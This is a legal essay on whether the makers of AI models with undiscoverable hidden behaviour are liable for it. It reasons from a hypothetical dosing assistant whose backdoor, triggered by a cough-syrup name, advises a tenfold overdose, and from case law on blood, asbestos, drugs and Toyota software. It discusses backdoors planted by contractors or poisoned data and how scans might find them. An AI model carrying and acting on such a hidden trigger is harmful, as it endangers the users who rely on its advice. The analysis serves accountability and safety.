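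The German and English reading seems better, largely because of the incentives it creates. On the Amsterdam reading, a producer is safe until somebody develops a workable test and liable afterwards, so an industry has some reason not to develop one. On the English reading, the industry is already paying for the injuries, and a good test would save it money. These incentives should matter more for AI than for blood, because the companies that would use the defence employ many of the people who could build a detector.

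An AI company can also choose not to sell a dosing app, whereas the English blood service had to supply hospitals.

No EU-level ruling has settled the disagreement in these cases. The 1997 judgment did not address it, as Burton J acknowledged, and the BGH saw no need to refer the bottle case to the European Court of Justice. A developer sued in a country without its own precedent could still argue for the Amsterdam reading, but the more fully reasoned decisions are against it.

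### Illinois and the blood shield statutes

Frances Cunningham entered MacNeal Memorial Hospital in Berwyn, Illinois, in 1960 to be treated for anaemia. She alleged that a transfusion there gave her serum hepatitis, the older name for hepatitis B. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the hospital asked the Supreme Court of Illinois to end her strict liability claim before trial. It argued that blood is not a product, that a hospital provides a service and does not sell blood, and that medical science had no means of detecting the virus.

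The court rejected all of this. Section 402A applies however careful the seller was, and the judges thought an excuse for undetectable impurities would bring negligence back. They went further than the European cases and said it was irrelevant whether anyone could detect the virus even in theory, so this version of strict liability had no development risk defence.

The hospital also relied on an exception for "unavoidably unsafe" products in the official commentary to section 402A. The standard example is the rabies vaccine, which can cause serious injury but is worth using because the disease is fatal. The court confined the exception to products that are dangerous even when pure and properly prepared, which excluded infected blood because it is impure. Oldham (1972), in *Strict Product Liability*, criticised this reasoning and treated blood as unavoidably unsafe. On that view, the decision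 could be sound only if the hospital could still avoid liability by showing reasonable care, for instance in selecting donors.

Hospitals were alarmed well before any jury heard the case. TIME's *Medicine* reported that a win for Cunningham had them "sweating blood". It also reported that more than 20,000 Americans had contracted serum hepatitis in the previous five years, many from transfusions.

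By the time of the ruling, about 25 state legislatures had already protected blood suppliers. Illinois followed with a law that took effect in July 1971, and most states eventually had such laws, known as blood shield statutes. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Exemption from strict liability* (1971) covers everyone involved in moving blood, tissue or organs from one person to another, including surgeons, hospitals and blood banks, and leaves them liable only for their own negligence or wilful misconduct. Supporters of such laws argued that lawsuits would make blood prohibitively expensive.

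Even without the statutes, strict liability would not have reached undetectable defects everywhere. Courts in New York and about a dozen other states had already rejected patients' claims, usually by calling a transfusion a service, so many of the statutes confirmed what judges were already doing. The statutes were also narrow. Lawmakers who sympathised with the hospitals exempted one product that patients cannot live without, but did not excuse makers of bottles or tinned meat whose defects were equally hard to find.

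AI developers could ask for their own shield from strict liability. A company selling a consumer dosing app would have a poor case for one, since its customers can read the dose on the packet instead. The maker of a diagnostic model that hospitals had come to depend on would have a better case. If either got a shield, the injured person would be left with a negligence claim, which is close to worthless when the defect was undetectable.

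A shield statute also has to describe the danger it covers, and the description can be too narrow. Maryland widened its statute in 1986 to include every disease a transfusion can transmit. A couple suing over HIV argued that the earlier version covered only serum hepatitis.

### One item or a whole production line

The bottler and the blood services supplied huge numbers of separate items, most of them harmless. A model does not fit this pattern easily, because its copies are identical. Either every copy of the dosing assistant contains the cough-syrup rule or none does.

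A court could treat the trained model as the single item. The relevant population is then all language models, an unknown number of which contain backdoors, and the assistant corresponds to the infected bag of blood. On the English reading, the defence fails once accessible knowledge includes the fact that language models can contain backdoors. This is close to the blood case, but the insurance argument is somewhat weaker. A blood service could predict one to three infected donations in every hundred and budget for them. Nobody has a comparable figure for commercial models, and insurers dislike losses that arrive together, which could happen here because a backdoor in a model exposes all its customers at once.

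Alternatively, the model is the production line and each customer's copy is an item, so every item matches every other. Burton J identified a non-standard product by comparing it with the rest of the series. The assistant would therefore count as standard, even though it does something the company never intended. He also defined a standard product as one that performs as the producer intends, which would make the assistant non-standard, but he did not have to choose between the two approaches in the blood case. If the assistant counted as standard, the injured user would lose the easy way to prove a defect and would have to argue from rival products, the price and any warnings. That should not be hard if the assistant advised taking ten times the safe dose.

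In Germany the choice of label could affect whether the defence is available, because the bottle case rules it out for manufacturing defects but allows it for some design defects. Burckhardt (2013), commenting on a later ruling by the same court, explains that the general risk of the chosen design must have been unrecognisable, rather than the specific defect that caused the damage. For the assistant, the general risk would be that of building on training data or a supplier's model that the company could not fully check. If that risk was known, the company loses the defence whether the defect is classed as manufacturing or design.

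The choice between "design defect" and "manufacturing defect" matters more for a kind of hidden behaviour that nobody has seen before. The defence could be available in both countries if the behaviour is treated as a design defect. If it is treated as a manufacturing defect, the defence could be available in England only until the problem becomes known, and never in Germany. The English defence would cover far more items than it does for blood, since a company might have supplied a million identical copies before anyone learned of the problem.

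A court that preferred the Amsterdam reading would have to ask whether a test could have found the rule in this particular model. The production-line view hurts the company here, because it makes it harder to argue that testing was impractical. The bottler's inspectors had a quarter of a second for each bottle, whereas an AI company can spend months on one examination that covers every copy.

The evidence may also be better with an AI model. Burton J had no specific evidence about individual donations, so he relied on the average performance of the tests, and a 40% detection rate was enough to favour the Authority. A model's weights are not used up, so if the company has kept them, experts can run the scan that was available at release on the same model that gave the advice and see whether it finds the rule.

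## Asbestos, drugs and implants: how American courts treat unknowable dangers

German courts do not allow the defence for manufacturing defects, and the American Restatement comes close to the same result because its definition of such defects leaves out foreseeability. Whether a court classes the cough-syrup rule as a manufacturing defect could therefore decide an American claim too. But American judges developed their views on undiscoverable dangers mostly in cases about missing warnings, and New Jersey's highest court at first rejected the defence entirely.

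### Asbestos in New Jersey

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) joined six lawsuits by people who had worked with asbestos, or by their survivors. Some of the exposure may have dated back to the 1930s, and the plaintiffs complained that the products had carried no warning before the 1960s. The makers replied that until then, American doctors had thought asbestos dangerous only in textile mills, where the dust was much thicker than in a shipyard. A federal judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could be treated as having known of the danger from the mid-1930s. Without settling that dispute, the New Jersey court assumed that the makers were right about the history and still struck out their defence.

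Under the state's earlier cases, a court assumed that the maker knew of the danger, then asked whether the product was reasonably safe. The makers wanted the court to assume only the knowledge that existed at the time. The judges thought this would bring negligence back, because it would excuse makers for their conduct when strict liability concerns the product. They repeated a question from the torts scholar Page Keeton, who asked why a maker should be liable for a risk that only a genius could have discovered but not for an equal risk that nobody could have.

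The makers also argued that nobody can build the cost of an unpredictable hazard into a product's price, so that cost would end up in everyone's insurance premiums. The court saw some truth in this but preferred spreading the cost to leaving it with the people who fell ill. It added that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, and that makers have a reason to spend more if they must pay for undiscovered hazards. It also thought that "knowability" would be almost impossible to decide at trial, because experts in the history of science would have to speculate about what someone could have found out in a given year, and then about what they could have found out if the makers had spent enough on research beforehand.

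The point about research applies especially to AI, because developers largely decide how much anyone studies their models. The point about trials is somewhat weaker if the weights are kept and experts can test them, though nobody can go back and do the research that a company chose not to fund.

In a footnote, however, the judges declined to say whether the defence was available when the complaint was about a missing safety device. A filter that checks the dosing assistant's answers seems closer to a safety device than to a warning, so *Beshada* would not necessarily have settled a claim about a missing filter.

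### Grey teeth and the retreat

New Jersey's courts retreated from this position two years later. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor and pharmacist, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin at least seven times between the autumn of 1960, when she was a baby, and the end of 1963. Her permanent teeth came in grey. Lederle, the drug's maker, said nobody knew of this side effect when it wrote its literature for doctors, and a jury found for the company.

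In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it. The court held that a maker must warn of dangers it knew of, or should have known of from information that was reasonably available or obtainable. "A warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing," it wrote. The court still treated the maker as an expert who keeps up with its field, and required the maker to prove that the information was not reasonably available or obtainable. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients could be enough, even without information from scientists.

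Lederle did badly on this standard. A 1959 article had reported dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses of tetracycline, the family of drugs to which Declomycin belongs. Lederle's expert answered that both the patients and the doses were unusual. But on 16 November 1962 Lederle proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. The FDA initially left Declomycin out because there was practically no clinical evidence about that drug, and the warning appeared only in December 1963. The trial judge had considered what Lederle knew in 1960. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong date because Feldman kept taking the drug for a year after the company clearly knew enough to warn doctors. It ordered a new trial, which she won, according to *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (New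 Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division).

Two parts of this reasoning would hurt an AI company. First, evidence about related products counted against Lederle even though the regulator thought the evidence about Declomycin itself too thin. If researchers had found backdoors in several assistants built on the same supplier's model, a company that used that model could hardly defend itself by saying that nobody had yet examined its own version. Second, the court looked past the date of sale, saying that knowledge acquired later can oblige the maker to take reasonable steps to notify customers. The dosing assistant gives new answers every day, so a company that learned of the rule in June would have no excuse for still not warning customers in September.

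*Beshada* survives in a narrow form. A 2020 opinion on the New Jersey Courts website still recites its rule for undiscoverable dangers. However, the court that issued *Beshada* later narrowed it, and an AI claimant could use it only if a court extended it.

### "Known or knowable" in California and Massachusetts

Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976 and said that asbestos there had damaged his lungs. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court ruled that the makers could try to show that nobody could have known of the danger at the concentrations their products gave off. California imposes strict liability for a missing warning only if the risk was "known or knowable" when the maker sold the product, judged by the best science and medicine that was "generally recognized and prevailing" at that time.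 The majority feared that any other rule would make manufacturers the insurers of everyone who used their products. It also did not want them to escape liability by printing warnings too broad to be useful.

The majority said this still differed from negligence. A maker whose own tests contradict other scientists' findings might reasonably decide not to warn. It might then win a negligence case, but it would lose under strict liability because the scientific community knew of the danger. Justice Mosk, who dissented in part, thought the distinction often made no practical difference, since both kinds of claim depend on what the maker knew or should have known.

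The phrase "generally recognized" makes California's test more favourable to makers than Europe's. On Howells' reading of the European test, a producer loses the defence once a finding has spread, even if only a minority of experts accept it. A Californian maker can probably keep the defence until the finding is more widely accepted. If researchers still disagreed about whether a new probe detected deception, a positive result for a model might defeat the defence in Europe before it did in California.

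Massachusetts had adopted a similar rule, relying partly on *Beshada*, but its Supreme Judicial Court changed course in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998). Florence Vassallo received silicone breast implants in 1977. When a surgeon removed them in 1993, one had ruptured, the other had pinholes, and her chest muscles had permanent scars. The court announced that a maker would no longer be liable for failing to warn of risks that were not reasonably foreseeable at the time of sale, or that reasonable testing could not have revealed. By the court's count, Massachusetts had been one of only four states with the stricter rule.

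The manufacturer was still liable despite the new rule, because the jury had also found it negligent, on evidence that it received 129 complaints of ruptured gel implants in 1976 alone. The gel it bought from another company had failed a ninety-day toxicity test. The manufacturer kept using the gel, and nothing in the record indicated that it ever repeated the test.

The court's main reason for the change was that the law should induce conduct that people are capable of, and nobody can warn of an unknowable risk. This answers only part of *Beshada*, because a maker that cannot disclose an unknowable danger can still pay for research that might make it knowable. The duty of reasonable testing partly addresses this, since the law treats a maker as knowing whatever such testing would reveal. But the duty seems to require makers to use existing tests, not to invent better ones, and there may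 be no test that works for hidden model behaviour.

*Vassallo* cites an earlier Massachusetts decision under which a company's failure to test is irrelevant unless the test would have produced useful information. So if the company behind the dosing assistant never ran a backdoor scan, its lawyers would try to show that a scan would have missed the cough-syrup rule.

Courts also differ on who must prove whether a danger was knowable. New Jersey puts the burden on the maker, while *Anderson* describes knowability as part of what the claimant must prove. According to the law firm Nutter's account of *Town of Westport v. Monsanto* (2017), a Massachusetts town lost its claim over PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, because it had not shown that their health risks were known. For an injured app user with no access to the model, who bears the burden could matter more than the wording of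 the test.

### Latex gloves in Wisconsin

Wisconsin continued for longer to hold manufacturers liable for dangers they could not have known about. Linda Green worked in a Milwaukee hospital, where she eventually used up to forty pairs of powdered latex gloves a shift. She developed a latex allergy and then asthma. When her symptoms began in 1989, people in health care generally did not know that latex could cause an allergy. One of her lawyers explained in Relias Media's *HCW awarded $1 million in latex liability trial* that they chose strict liability because even their own experts would have conceded that too little was known before 1989 or 1990 to blame the manufacturer's conduct.

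The trial judge told the jury that the maker could be liable even if it could not have known of the risk. The jury awarded $1 million, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Green v. Smith & Nephew AHP, Inc* (2001). It held that the gloves were defective because they were more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. It also said that foreseeability of the harm "plays no role" in the state's product liability law (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2001).

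The facts made the result less harsh on the maker than the rule alone would suggest. Its gloves contained more than a hundred times as much latex protein as ten of the twelve other brands in one comparison, and the company did not dispute that processes in use during the 1980s could have made gloves with less. The user of the dosing assistant could make a similar argument about the dose filter. It can block an overdose even if nobody has found the trigger, just as a manufacturer could reduce the protein in its gloves without understanding latex allergy.

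A Wisconsin Supreme Court dissent called the majority "seriously out of step" with the rest of the country, and the legislature moved the state closer to other states. The pattern jury instruction in the Wisconsin State Law Library's *Strict Liability* (2014), which lists *Green* among its cases, covers only lawsuits begun before 1 February 2011. In later suits, a statute requires claimants to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In *Murphy v. Columbus McKinnon* (2022), the state's highest court also kept the old test based on what consumers contemplate, which claimants had hoped would go. The vote was four to three, according to the law firm Stafford Rosenbaum. Claimants in design cases must now satisfy both requirements, as Orton and Wegrzyn explain in *Marching On* (2023). The state now requires more of claimants than the Restatement does, although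 it once did not accept a maker's ignorance of a danger as a defence.

### Section 2 of the Restatement

Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out the majority position. Courts and legislatures copy from the Restatement, though it is not a statute. Under Section 2(a), a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. Under Sections 2(b) and 2(c), which cover design and warnings, the claimant must show that a better design or warning could have reduced a foreseeable risk and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe".

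Wisconsin's statute, as published on FindLaw, follows the definitions of manufacturing and design defects in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability almost word for word. Under section 2(a) of the Restatement, a maker cannot defend against a manufacturing-defect claim by proving that it was careful or that no inspection would have caught the flaw.

State statutes add their own versions of the state-of-the-art defence. Some, like Missouri's, concern whether anyone could have known of the danger, while others, like New Jersey's, concern whether anyone could have built a safer product. New Jersey's judges had described the state of the art in design cases as going beyond industry custom to include other designs "within practical and technological limits" when the product went on sale.

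Evidence about the state of the art can end a case before trial. Lawyers Weekly's *Products liability* (2023) reports that a federal judge applying New York law ended a claim over MIRAgel, a surgical implant, in this way in 2023 because the defendant had presented essentially uncontested evidence that its product was state of the art. Someone suing over an AI model would need an expert who could describe a better model or safeguard using whatever access to the system the court allowed.

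### Is hidden behaviour a manufacturing defect?

The argument that it is a manufacturing defect starts from the words "intended design". An engineer can compare a bolt with a drawing. Nobody draws up a model's weights in advance, but some developers publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Suppose the company behind the dosing assistant had published a page promising that the assistant would give only the doses on the approved label. An answer of ten times that dose would depart from the page as plainly as a badly made bolt departs from its drawing. In the Texas case about the pickup's rear axle, the court recognised departures from a maker's "planned output" as well as from its specifications.

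Design law also seems a poor fit. It is meant for judging choices, such as whether a car company gave up too much safety for a lower price. Nobody at the app company chose the cough-syrup rule, and the rule has no benefit that a jury could weigh against its danger.

It should not matter much that every copy contains the rule. If a steelworks delivers bad steel and a factory makes a year's supply of bolts from it, every truck built that year will have a defective bolt, but that does not mean the trucks were badly designed.

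The trouble with this argument is that makers intend all their products to be safe. A car company wants its cars to stay upright, but a car that rolls over because it is too tall has a design defect. Lederle did not want Declomycin to turn children's teeth grey, but the New Jersey Supreme Court still described the drug as made the way its manufacturer intended, because nothing had gone wrong in producing it. By the same reasoning, the assistant's weights are exactly what the training process produced, so the cough-syrup rule is an unwanted side effect and belongs under design or warnings.

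A behavioural specification may be the wrong kind of document for section 2(a). It describes the result the developer wants, whereas a design drawing describes the product the factory is supposed to make. Anthropic's constitution says that training methods are imperfect and that the model may not fit the description. If every gap between a model and its specification were a manufacturing defect, almost every bad answer would be one, and AI developers would face very few design-defect claims.

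If the published document were decisive, companies would also have a reason to make it vaguer. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a related point in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* about judging a system by its vendor's claims: the vendor may have chosen specifications insufficient for the problem. They studied 283 reported failures of automated systems and listed design failures and implementation failures separately under the heading of engineering. Their categories explain how systems fail and were not meant to settle a legal claim.

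A better approach would be to look at how the rule got into the model. If a contractor slipped it in, the product differs from what the company planned, which looks like a manufacturing defect. If the company trained the model as planned on suitable data and the model still learned to misbehave, the fault lies in the plan, which makes it a design defect.

How to classify poisoned web pages depends on what the company meant to use. If it meant to use only pages from vetted medical sources and a forged page got through, the page resembles the bad steel. If it meant to use everything it could collect from the public internet, it got what it planned for, and the complaint is about the plan itself.

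The practical weakness of this approach is that an injured user may not know how the rule got into the model. The company holds the training records and would prefer the rule to be treated as a design defect, so it could gain from leaving the origin unclear. A court could extend the reasoning in *Feldman* and require the company to prove the origin, since the company is better placed to do so. This would be a new step, because *Feldman* shifted the burden of proof only on what the maker could have known.

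### What the label does in the dosing case

| The court treats the cough-syrup rule as | The user must show | Value to the company of proving that nobody could have found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| a manufacturing defect | a departure from the intended design | little or none |
| a design defect under section 2(b) | a foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative design | depends on how the court describes the risk |
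| a design defect under California's consumer-expectation test | that the assistant was less safe than ordinary users expect | possibly none |
| a warning defect under section 2(c) | a foreseeable risk that a reasonable warning would have reduced | considerable |

California has two alternative tests for a design defect, one based on consumer expectations and the other on weighing the design's benefits against its risks. Justice Broussard, who agreed with the result in *Anderson*, wrote separately that state-of-the-art evidence may be irrelevant when a claimant relies only on consumer expectations. The California Supreme Court majority left the point open. A user who asked an AI model for a safe dose and received a dangerous one would have a good case under the consumer-expectation test.

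Under section 2(b), much depends on whether the court treats the relevant risk as the trigger or the overdose. Nobody could have foreseen that the cough syrup's name would be the trigger, but anyone could have foreseen that a language model might sometimes give the wrong dose, and the filter guards against that whatever the cause. The user therefore has a good chance of winning even if the court doesn't classify the flaw as a manufacturing defect.

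Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) would go further. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, they argue that invented court citations in AI-written legal briefs are a foreseeable engineering risk, not a random glitch. To show this, they built a tiny model of attention, which a language model uses to weigh earlier text when choosing what comes next. They represented four kinds of content as vectors and calculated the model's response to a prompt. It produced two neutral statements, then six correct legal ones, then a falsehood.

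The calculation shows that such a mechanism can switch from good output to bad after a run of good answers. It is little help in predicting when a commercial model will do so, because the researchers chose the vectors themselves and used a single attention head, while real models have many. But a claimant under section 2(b) does not need to predict when a model will fail. Widespread experience of models inventing things is probably enough to make bad advice in general foreseeable. It is weaker evidence that a planted trigger was foreseeable, so a claimant would rely on published work about backdoors to show that.

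Whether the defect is classed as one of design or manufacturing matters more for a general-purpose assistant, where no simple filter is available. To win a design claim, the user would have to propose different training, different data or better screening, and show that it would have prevented the harm. If no known method would have removed the model's hidden rule, the design claim probably fails. A manufacturing claim could still succeed, because section 2(a) does not require an alternative design.

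A warning claim is the least promising. The company could not have warned users about a phrase it did not know was dangerous. It could have told them to check every dose against the packet, and a user who did so would have been safe. But courts may regard a notice that the assistant "can make mistakes" as the kind of warning the judges in *Feldman* and *Anderson* thought worthless, so a company that gives one can't be confident that it has met its duty to warn. The claimant may still be unable to show that a more specific warning was possible.

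### Is an AI model a product at all?

None of these categories applies unless the assistant is a product. American courts have long exempted some services from strict liability. The court in *Feldman* discussed older cases in which a dentist was not strictly liable when a needle broke in a patient's jaw, but a beauty salon was strictly liable for a perm that caused dermatitis. The dentist was selling professional skill that people need for their health. The court refused to extend this protection to drug companies, which sell goods for profit. The app company is closer to a drug company, because it is a business supplying the same software to everyone, though it might compare itself to a pharmacist giving advice.

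The most important ruling on a chatbot so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's app, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling remains one trial judge's decision on whether a complaint could proceed.

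Judge Conway's distinction would be hard to apply in the dosing case, because the injury came from words on a screen, which the company would call expression. The user's better answer is that the complaint concerns how the software behaves. The software multiplies a dose by ten when a particular phrase appears, and it would be just as defective if it sent the figure to a pill dispenser. A claim that a chatbot holds harmful opinions would be harder to frame as a complaint about behaviour.

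Families have since brought similar claims against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued that August in California, alleging design and warning defects in ChatGPT. Their complaint, like those over medication advice, concerns behaviour that they say the company knew about or could have prevented, so it does not directly raise the undiscoverable-defect defence. Restrepo and colleagues also point to *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York trial court let product liability claims about an algorithm's design survive a motion to dismiss. They add that courts have no settled doctrine for failures by AI legal-research tools.

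Congress could settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. For hidden behaviour, how any such law treats foreseeability matters more than how it classifies AI. If a statute required a foreseeable risk for every kind of defect, developers would have roughly the protection they have under *Vassallo*. If it kept section 2(a)'s rule for manufacturing defects, courts would still have to resolve the argument about intended design.

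## Toyota's software and Boston Scientific's pacemakers: proving a defect nobody can locate

Courts reach the arguments about labels and defences only if the claimant can prove that something was wrong with the product. If hidden behaviour was too hard for the company to find, the victim may not be able to prove it either. Suppose that, in the dosing example, the user did not save the conversation and the company deletes its logs after thirty days. The company could then say that the assistant gave the right dose and the user misread it. Drivers who sued Toyota over sudden acceleration had much the same problem.

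### A car that kept no record

In October 2013 James Selna, a federal judge in California, had to decide whether one of these claims could go to a jury. His order, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), concerns a crash in Georgia in April 2009. Ida Starr St. John had stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign in front of a school. She testified that the car "went wild" when she took her foot off the brake, and that braking did not stop it. It crossed the school grounds and hit a tree and then a brick column. Toyota said she had pressed the wrong pedal. She later died, and her estate continued the claim.

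The estate's experts had read the source code of the computer that controlled the Camry's throttle. They said that software bugs could corrupt the computer's memory and that this could stop a "task", one of the programs the computer ran side by side. One large task, called Task X in court, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran fail-safes. If Task X stopped, the throttle stayed where it was, and the fail-safe would not start until the driver took her foot off the brake for about a fifth of a second, which a driver in a runaway car is unlikely to do.

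None of this explained how a stationary car could suddenly accelerate. One expert found a bug that might have opened the throttle almost fully from idle, but he conceded that nobody had tested it, although it could be tested. Selna excluded this evidence. The experts identified no other specific fault, and the Camry's computer did not record software failures.

Selna still let the claims for defective design and failure to warn proceed. He reasoned that Georgia law does not require a claimant to identify the precise defect. Jurors who believed that St. John had not touched the accelerator would necessarily be finding that the car had malfunctioned. They could then infer a design defect from her account and the expert evidence on what memory corruption can do. The estate had also proposed alternative designs, including an override that would compare the brake with the throttle itself. Like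 the dose filter, the override would guard against the danger whatever its cause.

The judge would not fault the experts for "failing to test the untestable". One of them had counted more than 16 million possible combinations of dead tasks, and the effects of each could vary with what the car was doing. The judge also did not think Georgia's highest court would make a claimant "trace the untraceable". He relied on an older Georgia case about a tyre whose blowout destroyed the material that might have shown the flaw. The judges in that case thought it untenable for a maker to escape liability because the defect had destroyed the evidence of its own existence.

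This was one trial judge's prediction of Georgia law. He acknowledged that no published Georgia decision had allowed circumstantial evidence to prove a design defect, and that a federal court in Georgia had recently required expert evidence of both the defect and its role in the accident. He let the experts describe what might have gone wrong, but not testify that it caused this crash, because he found the connection too tenuous. Jurors could still draw that conclusion because they could decide whether to believe St. John, whereas the experts could only assume that she was right.

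The user who lost the conversation could make a similar case with their own testimony about what the screen showed and expert evidence that models can contain hidden rules. But if a published scan can detect backdoors and the weights are available, the user's expert should run it before the trial, because otherwise the expert's evidence could be excluded as the bug was.

### The Bookout verdict

A jury in Oklahoma decided a similar case on 24 October 2013. Jean Bookout, aged 76, was leaving a highway in September 2007 when her 2005 Camry would not slow down. It crashed into an embankment, injuring her severely and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The jury awarded $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). Toyota had won three earlier jury trials over sudden acceleration, but none had involved the software defect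 alleged here.

The software expert was Michael Barr, who had also worked on the St. John case. He spent more than 20 months reading Toyota's source code in a guarded room that nobody could take paper into or out of, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm campaigning for a federal safety rule on vehicle electronics. He found 81,514 breaches of a voluntary coding standard for the car industry. He testified that parts of the code were too complex to test reliably, that the program meant to detect dead tasks could not detect when a major one had died, and that the software threw away error codes.

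The Oklahoma judge, unlike Selna, let Barr give an opinion on what caused the crash, and Barr said it was more likely than not the death of Task X. The theory fitted Bookout's crash better than St. John's, since a throttle that freezes open is most dangerous in a car already moving. There was also physical evidence, because Bookout had pulled the parking brake and one rear tyre had left a 150-foot skid mark. Her lawyer said the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, so it is hard to tell how much the software evidence alone influenced it.

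The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* asked the jurors only which side should win the product liability claim, not what the fault was. They rejected a separate claim of deceit but found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of Bookout's rights. Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set punitive damages, and continued to deny any defect. No appeal court reviewed the verdict.

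Toyota could cite a NASA study that had found no flaw in its electronics. Barr answered that NASA's engineers were short of time, had not seen all the code, and had wrongly believed that the 2005 Camry had hardware protection against memory errors. An AI company that relies on a clean report from an outside evaluator should expect the same questions about access.

Much of the evidence against Toyota concerned how it wrote software. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor, told the jury that good practice allows almost no global variables, which are values that any part of a program can change, and that Toyota had more than 10,000. Such evidence is harder to use against an AI developer, because a complaint that the product is unreadable would apply to every language model. The user would do better to criticise choices that vary between companies, such as training on unvetted web pages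 or giving a contractor unsupervised access.

### Seventeen to twenty times the normal risk

The two Camry claims depended on what had happened in one car. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice went further in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13) and allowed a claimant to prove a defect from the record of a whole product series. In 2005 the importer of a line of pacemakers had told doctors that a seal might gradually degrade and drain the battery early (Reuters, *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery*, 2015). It recommended that they consider replacing the devices. Surgeons did so, and a German health insurer sued for the cost.

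The removed pacemakers had been destroyed without being tested, according to Courthouse News. The insurer could not show that either patient's device had a bad seal. It relied on expert evidence that this model was 17 to 20 times as likely as normal to fail early. In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety* reports that figure as the German court's finding.

The EU Court of Justice held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective without proof that the individual item is. Under European law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and someone whose life depends on a pacemaker is entitled to expect a great deal. On that view, the abnormal risk is itself the defect, so the pacemaker is defective from the day it is implanted, even if its seal would never have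 failed.

A relative failure rate does not show how many devices were faulty. If 1 in 1,000 ordinary pacemakers failed early (an invented rate), 17 to 20 in 1,000 of these would have failed early, and at least 98% of the patients would have had a device that did not. In the blood case, by contrast, Mr Justice Burton treated only the infected bags as defective.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling extends. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, read it as covering only products that vulnerable people depend on and that could do abnormally great damage. Hunton, a law firm, regretted that the Court had used language broad enough to cover any product. Recital 30, in the preamble to the European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives West some support because it discusses the rule in the context of especially high-risk products, such as life-sustaining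 medical devices. It also requires that another product in the series has "already proven to be defective", which sounds stricter than requiring only a potential defect.

### From one copy of a model to all of them

If a researcher types the cough syrup's name into their own copy of the assistant and gets the overdose advice, that should prove the defect in every copy of the same version, because the copies are identical. The user would not need to rely on *Boston Scientific*, as they might with pacemakers, where one faulty device only raises the odds that the next is faulty.

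The company's best answer would be that the two copies were different. It may have updated the model between the user's question in September and the researcher's test in November. The same weights can also behave differently under different hidden instructions from the company, and most assistants choose their words partly at random, so a trigger might work only some of the time. The user therefore needs to know which version and settings produced the advice. The demonstration also doesn't prove that the trigger caused the bad advice, because if the user's question did not contain the phrase, the advice must have had another cause.

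*Boston Scientific* would be more useful for different products built on one supplier's model. Researchers might examine ten health apps built on the same model and find that four have inherited a backdoor. An eleventh app has shut down, and nobody can examine it. A claimant could argue that all eleven belong to one group with an abnormal risk. The argument seems reasonable for an app that gives sick people dosing advice and weak for one that drafts emails. A court might also decide that separately fine-tuned models are not a production series.

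### Disclosure under Article 9

Barr could see Toyota's code only through a court case, and only in a guarded room. Under Article 9 of the European Union's new Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees them. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to recital 42, disclosure can include new documents that the defendant must compile from what it holds.

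The user of the dosing assistant would want at least the following:

- the log of the conversation, with the exact wording, the model version, the settings and any hidden instructions;
- the weights of that version, or supervised access to a machine that runs it;
- the records of red-teaming and backdoor scans before release, including scans that the company considered and did not run;
- any training data that mentions the syrup, and a record of who could change the data;
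- complaints from other users, and any fixes made after the injury.

The company would most strongly resist handing over the weights, since a leaked copy could give a competitor the whole product. A court could reasonably let the user's expert query the model on the company's premises, an arrangement much like Barr's. The court would probably reject a request for all the training data as disproportionate, but searching the data for one brand name takes little effort.

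Disclosure covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. A small app company that rents its model from a supplier may never have held the weights, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The user could avoid this problem by also suing the supplier as the maker of a defective component. The company can ask the user for disclosure too, and would want their phone and medical records.

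### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lets a court presume a defect in four situations. The company can rebut each presumption.

| Ground for presuming a defect | What the user would show | How the company might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | the company did not hand over evidence it had to disclose | prove from other evidence that the assistant was safe |
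| Breach of safety rules | the assistant broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | prove that it was safe despite the breach |
| Obvious malfunction | an ordinary question produced the overdose advice that caused the injury | prove that the user had told the assistant to invent a dose for a story |
| Excessive difficulty | proof is excessively difficult, and a defect is likely | dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or replay the conversation |

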